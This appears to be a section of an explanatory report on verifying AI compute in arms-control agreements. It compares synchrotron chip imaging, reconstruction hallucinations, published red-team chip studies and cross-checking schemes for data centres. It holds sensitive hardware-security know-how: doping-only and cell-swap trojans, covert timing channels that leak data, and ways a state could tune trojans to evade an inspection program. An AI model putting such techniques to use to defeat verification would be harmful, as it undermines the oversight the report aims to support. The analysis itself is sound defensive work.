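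Networks trained on earlier images make stronger assumptions. Fang and colleagues trained a network on nine X-ray volumes of mouse brain and used it to fill the missing cone in a simulated scan of a tenth. Their program alternates between making the image look more like brain tissue and making it fit the measurements. It recovered about 49 per cent of the energy in the cone, a measure of how much detail is present, compared with 11 per cent for a conventional iterative method. Its average error over the whole volume was about a fifth lower than the conventional method's. However, the scores for the cone compare only the strength of the Fourier waves and ignore their phases, which determine where the detail lies, so a program could score well and still put a wire in the wrong place.

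Brain tissue is irregular, so missing structure is hard to guess. Fang and colleagues note that most earlier methods for this problem were developed on circuit boards and chips, whose structures vary less. A network trained on chips could probably fill the gaps more convincingly, and would be more likely to replace a trojan with normal circuitry.

### When an image fits the data but is wrong

Hallucinations are false but realistic details in a reconstruction. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible flaws, which a viewer can often spot in the image, from plausible details that only a comparison with the real object would expose. False details that look plausible are the greater danger in a chip inspection, because an invented stretch of ordinary wiring would not stand out. The paper also notes that agreement with the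 measurements does not directly test whether the visible details are true.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an image fits the data to within the noise, any false detail in it can change the data by no more than twice the noise. Suppose the noise is at most 3 units, which makes the limit 6. The program might leave out a hidden wire that changes the data by 5 units, because the same measurements could fit the chip with or without it. If the wire changes the data by 7 units, no image without it can fit. The proof assumes that noise never exceeds a fixed level, which is only roughly true of X-ray counts.

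Iagaru and colleagues also prove that better software cannot remove the problem. If two realistic chips fit the same data, any program that picks one will be wrong when the real chip is the other. The only remedy is to collect new data, which at a synchrotron could mean scanning from a different angle or for longer.

Reconstructed images can look good and still contain false details. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of brain scans that used AI to speed up the imaging, in which quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases but 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. Li and Rosellon-Inclan (2025), in *CHEM*, found that U-shaped networks, a popular design for image reconstruction, tend to hallucinate, and saw plausible but false details in astronomical images. Kang and colleagues used a network of this general shape, but it had no training images to copy from,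 so it may behave differently. Nobody appears to have checked it for false wires.

Disagreement between repeated runs is one possible warning sign. Fang and colleagues ran their program 20 times with different random noise and mapped where the images varied. They varied most in areas affected by the missing cone. A similar map of a chip would show inspectors where to scan again. But Iagaru and colleagues warn that such maps can make a hallucination look certain. If every chip in the training data had a connector at a certain kind of junction, all 20 runs might draw one there, and the map would show no uncertainty.

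### Planting a change to see whether it survives

A more direct test is to plant a small change in the data and check that the program shows it. The inspectors would calculate how an extra wire or a missing connector would alter the diffraction patterns, add that difference to real scan data, and rerun the whole reconstruction. If the planted change disappears or looks like normal circuitry, they can't trust the program to reveal a real change of the same kind. This is a proposal, and no one seems to have published such a test on chip images from a synchrotron.

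Several precautions would make the test harder to pass by luck or design:

- The inspectors should choose the changes after the programmers have fixed the code and settings.
- Some changes should lie in the poorly measured directions, and some should break a regular pattern, such as a block of memory, where the program would have most reason to restore it.
- A different program should calculate the altered patterns. If the reconstruction program does it, any mistake in its forward model will cancel out and the test will be too easy.

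Unlike the blind test chips, these changes need no extra beamtime, so the inspectors could try many more. If the program shows all of 299 planted changes, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 100 changes of that kind. At the speed Kang and colleagues reported, 299 separate runs would take about 11 days on two graphics processors. The test covers only the software, so the inspectors would still need physical test chips to check the polishing, the scan and the detector.

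### A published set of chip images

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the best model so far for publishing this kind of evidence. It used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A red team made ten changes to the design of each chip, and a blue team had to find them without being told where they were. The red team altered the design files because it could no longer alter the finished chips, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains.

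The blue team used an electron microscope, not X-rays. The team removed the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, which contains the standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. An algorithm then compared every cell with the design file. For four of the changes on each chip, the chip had a working cell where the file showed only filler, and for six it had a different working cell from the one in the file.

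| Chip generation | Cells checked | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dust or debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. Puschner and colleagues expected better microscopes and algorithms to improve the results.

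The microscope covered nearly a square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip in 36 hours, about 1,000 times as fast as the fine X-ray scan of 2019. But it recorded only one layer and destroyed the chip. Like much research on hardware security, the study assumed that the original layout contained no trojans.

The researchers then put the images and their code online, and others improved on the result without access to the chips. In 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reported a new method that found all the replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. The method also reduced false alarms among replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but on the 65-nanometre chip false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because it misclassified bright spots in the images as connectors. Certain cells that do different jobs also look the same in these images,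 so no algorithm could tell them apart.

### How much to publish

Publication worked well in this case partly because the researchers had designed the chips themselves and no owner objected. Even so, they limited the public layouts to the outlines of the cells, with code names in place of their functions, according to the record for *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022). Cells of the same type share a code name, so outsiders can check whether they look alike without learning from the file what they do. The public files also omit the positions of the planted changes, but other researchers can ask for them.

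A chip owner could publish a similarly reduced layout, but an engineer who knew the manufacturer's standard cells could still recognise them by shape in the images. X-ray data would also show the wiring above the cells. The owner can't take the data back once they are public, and a future program may extract details that nobody can see today.

Openness also helps people who want to deceive the inspectors. With the code and some sample data, a state could test trojans in simulation until it found one that the program missed. Keeping the code secret would offer little protection, because a capable state could write a similar program. The inspectors would do better to keep secret which regions they will scan and which planted changes they will use.

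A government that wanted to discredit a chip could also use the public data to make a false accusation. It could run a method that produces thousands of false alarms, pick the most suspicious-looking one and announce a trojan. Other experts could refute this by analysing the same data, but the story might already have spread. The two states could limit the damage by publishing their agreed program and threshold for an alarm along with the data.

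The case for releasing everything is strong for a verification chip with a published design, because it has few secrets to protect and people other than the inspector could then challenge the host's image. For a secret AI accelerator, the owner could publish only the final fingerprint of the data and keep the rest behind an information barrier. If the inspector disputed one wire, the owner could release just the patterns that cover it. Anyone could then reconstruct that spot, although the slanted beam would also reveal some of the surrounding circuits.

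## When a trusted image is not enough, and schemes that need none

Suppose every safeguard works, and both states accept that an image shows the inspected chip exactly as it is. The inspector could still be wrong to rely on that chip. The argument against building an agreement on imaged chips has three premises:

- Some trojans barely show in an image.
- A chip can match its layout and still contain a flaw that its designer put there.
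- Decades of work on nuclear inspections have produced no accepted way to prove that electronics have no hidden functions.

If all three hold, a clean image makes a trojan less likely but can't establish that a rival's chip is safe to rely on, even if nobody swaps the chip afterwards. Some researchers therefore want inspections that don't need a chip both sides trust.

### Trojans that images miss

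Manufacturers dope silicon, which means adding small amounts of elements such as boron or phosphorus to change how it conducts electricity. Huang describes a 2013 paper by Becker and colleagues that proposed making trojans only by changing the doping of some transistors, which leaves the wires exactly where the layout puts them. Huang expects such a change to go undetected by electron microscopes, X-ray ptychography and infrared cameras. Dopants typically make up less than one atom in a hundred, so they hardly affect how the silicon scatters X-rays.

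Special kinds of electron microscopy can show differences in doping. But *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, by Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, warns that imaging a whole chip this way would be costly and difficult. It would also require opening the chip, and the main advantage of X-rays is that they avoid this.

Dorschel and colleagues used the public electron-microscope images of four chips from the red-team experiment to study why trojans were harder to find on the 28-nanometre chip. Better microscopes would help if blurry images were the cause, but might not if the standard cells themselves looked alike.

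To remove the blur from the comparison, they combined 50 examples of each type of cell and recorded the positions of its vertical connectors. They then compared cells of the same width that do different jobs and scored each pair from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs on the 28-nanometre chip scored 1, as did one pair on each of the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. In most of the most similar pairs, one cell outputs the opposite of the other.

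A few such swaps could do serious damage. In design files for a small open-source processor, replacing at most three cells made every program pass the check that protects sensitive memory. The team did not manufacture the altered processor. The result applies to images of the back of a chip. A synchrotron would also show the wiring above, but this might not reveal the swap because the replacement cells' lowest connections match those of the originals.

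A cooperative designer can fix this weakness with little extra circuit area. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software to avoid the nine cell types in the five identical pairs, which increased the circuit's area by only 0.013 per cent. A saboteur at the factory could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. The fix does not address doping, and the study assumes that the designer is honest.

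### Flaws from the designer

A hostile designer can put a flaw in the mathematics that a chip correctly carries out, where no image would show it. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards that may have been weakened on purpose. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method for generating random numbers. If the suspicion is right, a chip that followed the standard could match its layout in every detail, and whoever knew the secret could still predict its supposedly random numbers.

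Aarne and Petrie expect flaws in a chip's physical defences, such as a casing that detects tampering, to be even harder to spot than flaws in its encryption. Cryptographers have established ways to analyse a code, but the study of physical defences is less mature. Commercial designs may also contain honest mistakes, since companies hurry to release new chips and few customers can judge a chip's security. An inspector who found one might be unable to tell it from a deliberate backdoor.

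### The record of trusted electronics in arms control

In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports the third premise by quoting "one review", which reports "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The link leads to a research paper, not a review: *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues. Kemp and his colleagues were proposing a way to check warheads without relying on electronics or software, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of electronics.

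Kütt and Glaser (2019) reviewed the instruments in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* and concluded that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted information barrier. By their standard, the owner must allow the instrument to measure a secret warhead, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result. No instrument had met both conditions. Most of the designers had aimed for simplicity, but one American system used five computers and a later one ran a version of Windows XP.

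Other physicists also doubt that information barriers can be trusted. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that a barrier only moves the problem from the warhead to the electronics. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), it may never be possible to prove satisfactorily that a barrier has no backdoor.

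Actual inspections have used much simpler equipment. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed only basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, as Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. The inspected side could take eight hours to examine and partly dismantle a counter, and it stored the equipment between uses. The inspectors mostly tested whether the counter responded to a radioactive source. Vavrek and colleagues consider authentication an open problem.

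This record doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because governments have not yet needed a finished instrument for a real dismantlement agreement. Many of the researchers quoted here also had an alternative to promote. But some of them, including Kütt and Glaser, tried to build trusted electronics themselves.

Kütt and Glaser built their information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has about 4,200 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and worked out its complete circuit. The chip dates from the 1970s, when nobody could have planned a backdoor for an inspection instrument that did not yet exist. The barrier took two to three minutes to detect subtle differences in radiation.

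Rivals might therefore trust the 6502 partly because of its image, which they could make without a synchrotron. But the chip is far too slow to monitor modern AI. The Apple can take in at most about 20,000 one-byte readings a second. Cankaya estimates in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that a data centre with 100,000 AI accelerators might need a connection of 400 gigabits a second, about 2.5 million times the Apple's maximum rate.

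### What imaging and testing can still do

Huang replies to the doping problem by pointing out that Becker and colleagues attacked circuits with no defences. A designer could add a self-test that mixes data from the chip's normal work into a checksum, a number that summarises the chip's state. A trojan would then need extra circuitry to fake the right checksum, and the more data the test used, the more circuitry it would need. Huang estimates that on a 28-nanometre chip, a few bits of data would require a trojan of several square micrometres, large enough to detect with an infrared camera.

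This calculation is rough, and nobody seems to have tested it on a real trojan. Huang adds that other tests may be necessary to stop a saboteur from scattering the circuitry across the chip. The defence also works better against a factory than against the chip's designer, who could write a self-test that ignores the trojan, so the inspector would need a say in the design.

Even an imperfect inspection makes cheating riskier. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in 1,000 finished devices and imaging at least some of those. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If the saboteur had altered only one, the chance would be 0.1 per cent. Sampling therefore protects better against secretly training a model, which would take many altered devices, than against stealing one, which Aarne and Petrie warn might take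 a single device.

Publishing the design lets outsiders look for flaws in it. Aarne and Petrie give OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source security projects, as examples to build on. They think experts can check a chip's logic and software fairly well even when someone else wrote them, but they would prefer the rival states to work together on the physical defences from the start.

Inspectors can also test a device's behaviour. Vavrek and colleagues propose fuzz testing, in which the inspector feeds a device a secret sequence of random settings and records what it does. After the inspected side has had the device, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the results. In one of their examples, the inspected side makes a radiation detector count 10 per cent too many gamma rays, but only during the hour of the inspection. Setting the detector's clock to random times can expose this change.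 The method detected both kinds of tampering the team tried.

Fuzz testing needs a clean device for the first recording, so it can't reveal a trojan that was there from the beginning. It could also miss a trojan with a rare trigger. If the trojan responded only to one 64-bit number, an inspector trying a million numbers a second would need almost 600,000 years to try them all.

### Letting each side check with its own chips

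Cankaya would avoid the problem by having each side rely only on chips it made itself. The system would monitor the work of AI accelerators in a guarded data centre, without anyone having to trust the accelerators:

1. A device that the inspector trusts reads the traffic between the AI servers and the outside world, and computes fingerprints of it.
2. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the device sends out. The owner computes the same fingerprints and confirms that the device is sending nothing else.
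3. The owner's relay turns the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back into light, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's device, which checks that the relay has not changed the fingerprints.
4. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random. The owner has to bring the matching data to an isolated room in the data centre, where each side's computer repeats the AI computation.
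5. The result leaves the room only if the two computers agree. If they disagree, the two sides investigate.

The owner's secrets stay in the building, and the inspector receives only fingerprints and agreed results. A trojan in one side's computer can't produce a false result unless the other side's computer makes the same mistake.

The relay must also change the signals' timing, because a device can send a message by slightly delaying its data. Cankaya cites a calculation that an ordinary one-gigabit link could leak up to 81,913 bits a second this way, or nearly 900 megabytes a day. A malicious device could also leak one bit each time it deliberately fails, so the two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

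Under this scheme, inspectors would inspect a building instead of chips. Guards, cameras or sensors would continuously monitor the perimeter, the inspector's cables, and everyone who entered and what they touched. They would also watch for suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. From time to time, inspectors would examine a random sample of the optical parts and seals and check who had made each device.

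The optical parts are much easier to inspect than chips. The simplest splitter is just fused glass, which is transparent, so an inspector can examine it with a microscope. The inspector only has to confirm that it contains no electronics, whereas a chip inspector may have to find one wrong transistor among billions. If a splitter needs closer study, staff can replace it immediately and take the original to a laboratory. They can also ensure that a link carries data in only one direction by leaving the light source out of the receiving end.

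The equipment at the ends of the fibres is harder to trust, because a receiver needs a complex processor to turn light into data. Cankaya says it takes years and expensive infrastructure to secure such processors well enough for even one country's security agencies. A state without advanced chip factories would probably have to rely on an ally. Repeating AI computations also takes powerful hardware that nobody can fully check, so Cankaya proposes that a much simpler device control it and handle the security-critical tasks.

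Cankaya and colleagues have tested their design for the device on the outgoing link only in simulation. On its own, the device would make it harder for the owner to get the results of a forbidden computation out secretly, but it would not stop the owner from running one inside the data centre. To catch the computation, the inspectors would have to rely on the random checks and on knowing about all the hardware in the building.

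### Two processors that must agree

Aarne and Petrie propose a device that would keep the verification chip without requiring either of two rival blocs to trust the other's version. Each bloc would design and manufacture a processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside the blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not working together.

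The circuit that compares the outputs would need protection, because anyone who controlled it could make the processors appear to agree. Aarne and Petrie would therefore put the device in an enclosure that both blocs trust, or put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Inspectors would have to examine these enclosures for tampering and make sure that no data bypassed either processor. These checks are easier than proving that the processors contain no trojans, but harder than inspecting glass fibres. Cankaya's scheme needs no shared comparison circuit, because each side compares the data for itself.

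A bloc could use the lock to disable its rival's AI accelerators by designing its own processor to give a wrong answer on command. In Cankaya's scheme, a false disagreement would delay a report but wouldn't stop the AI servers. The two processors could also share a flaw if both followed a bad specification, so the specification would still need public review.

Aarne and Petrie leave the engineering details for later. They hope the added security would cost little compared with the AI accelerator, so that a second processor might raise the extra cost from, say, 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

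### Instruments an inspector could own

States that still want images could use instruments that the inspector owns, including electron microscopes, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Another possibility is the tabletop X-ray machine at NIST. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, report that an improved version imaged a small part of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours. Owning the instrument removes the foreign host but leaves other people to trust:

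| Instrument | Whom the inspector has to trust | What the owner risks |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrotron with an outside host | The host, its suppliers and everyone who handles the chip | The host could copy the design or falsify the result |
| Inspector's electron microscope | Its own staff, the microscope's maker and whoever guarantees that the sample matches the chips in use | The inspector could copy the design or invent a trojan |
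| Inspector's laboratory X-ray machine | Its own staff, the suppliers of the machine and its detector, and usually whoever guarantees the match | The inspector could copy the design or invent a trojan |
| Inspector's infrared camera, used where the chip is installed | Its own staff and the camera's maker | The inspector sees the chip's larger blocks and could misreport them |

The NIST machine uses a detector from Dectris, which also supplies the synchrotrons, so an inspector who bought a similar machine to avoid relying on a foreign host might still rely on the same detector maker. Preparing a chip for the machine involves thinning it and coating it with platinum, so the inspected chip would probably serve only as a sample representing other chips.

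An infrared camera can examine the very chip in use, so nobody has to vouch for a sample. It can't see the smallest features, so Huang would combine it with self-tests. The inspector would then also have to trust whoever designed the tests.

Results from any of these instruments, like those from the inspector's own synchrotron, would do little to persuade the owner or a third country.

### Whether to keep trying to build trusted chips

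Cankaya recommends giving very low priority to general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rivals can both trust. Proving that a chip contains no trojan is hard, and attackers keep finding new ways to hide one. Cankaya also wants a system that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, whereas replacing the leading accelerators with monitored ones would take years.

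Aarne and Petrie accept that the first verification chips would be imperfect, but expect that states could reach very high assurance given enough time. They rely on other safeguards as well as images, so a saboteur would have to alter the factory's equipment without the overseers noticing, get the altered chips past random testing, and hope that the final inspection missed them. Aarne and Petrie think it would then be easier to compromise the chips in other ways.

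The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Cankaya accepts that open designs and supply chains could also create mutual trust and add another layer of protection. Aarne and Petrie include rival processors among their options because states may fail to agree on a single design.

Part of the disagreement is about how much certainty is necessary. Cankaya's scheme relies on deterrence and doesn't require proof that cheating is impossible. There is a good reason to hold an imaged chip to a higher standard. The inspector in Cankaya's scheme can check new data every day, and a cheat has to escape detection every time, but a trojan that escapes one inspection of the chip could stay hidden for years and might need to work only once.

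Cankaya's system can report what happens in a guarded data centre, but it can't control an AI accelerator moved elsewhere. A trusted chip built into the accelerator could go with it and might block forbidden work. For a near-term agreement about a limited number of large data centres, cross-checking looks like the better investment, though somebody still has to build a physical version and test it against attacks. States that want rules to stay with the hardware have more reason to keep working on trusted chips.

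Synchrotrons would still be useful under cross-checking. Each state would need to be confident in its own chips, which may depend on foreign machinery, software or materials. It could image samples of them at its own facility, without a rival present and without having to convince anyone else of the results.
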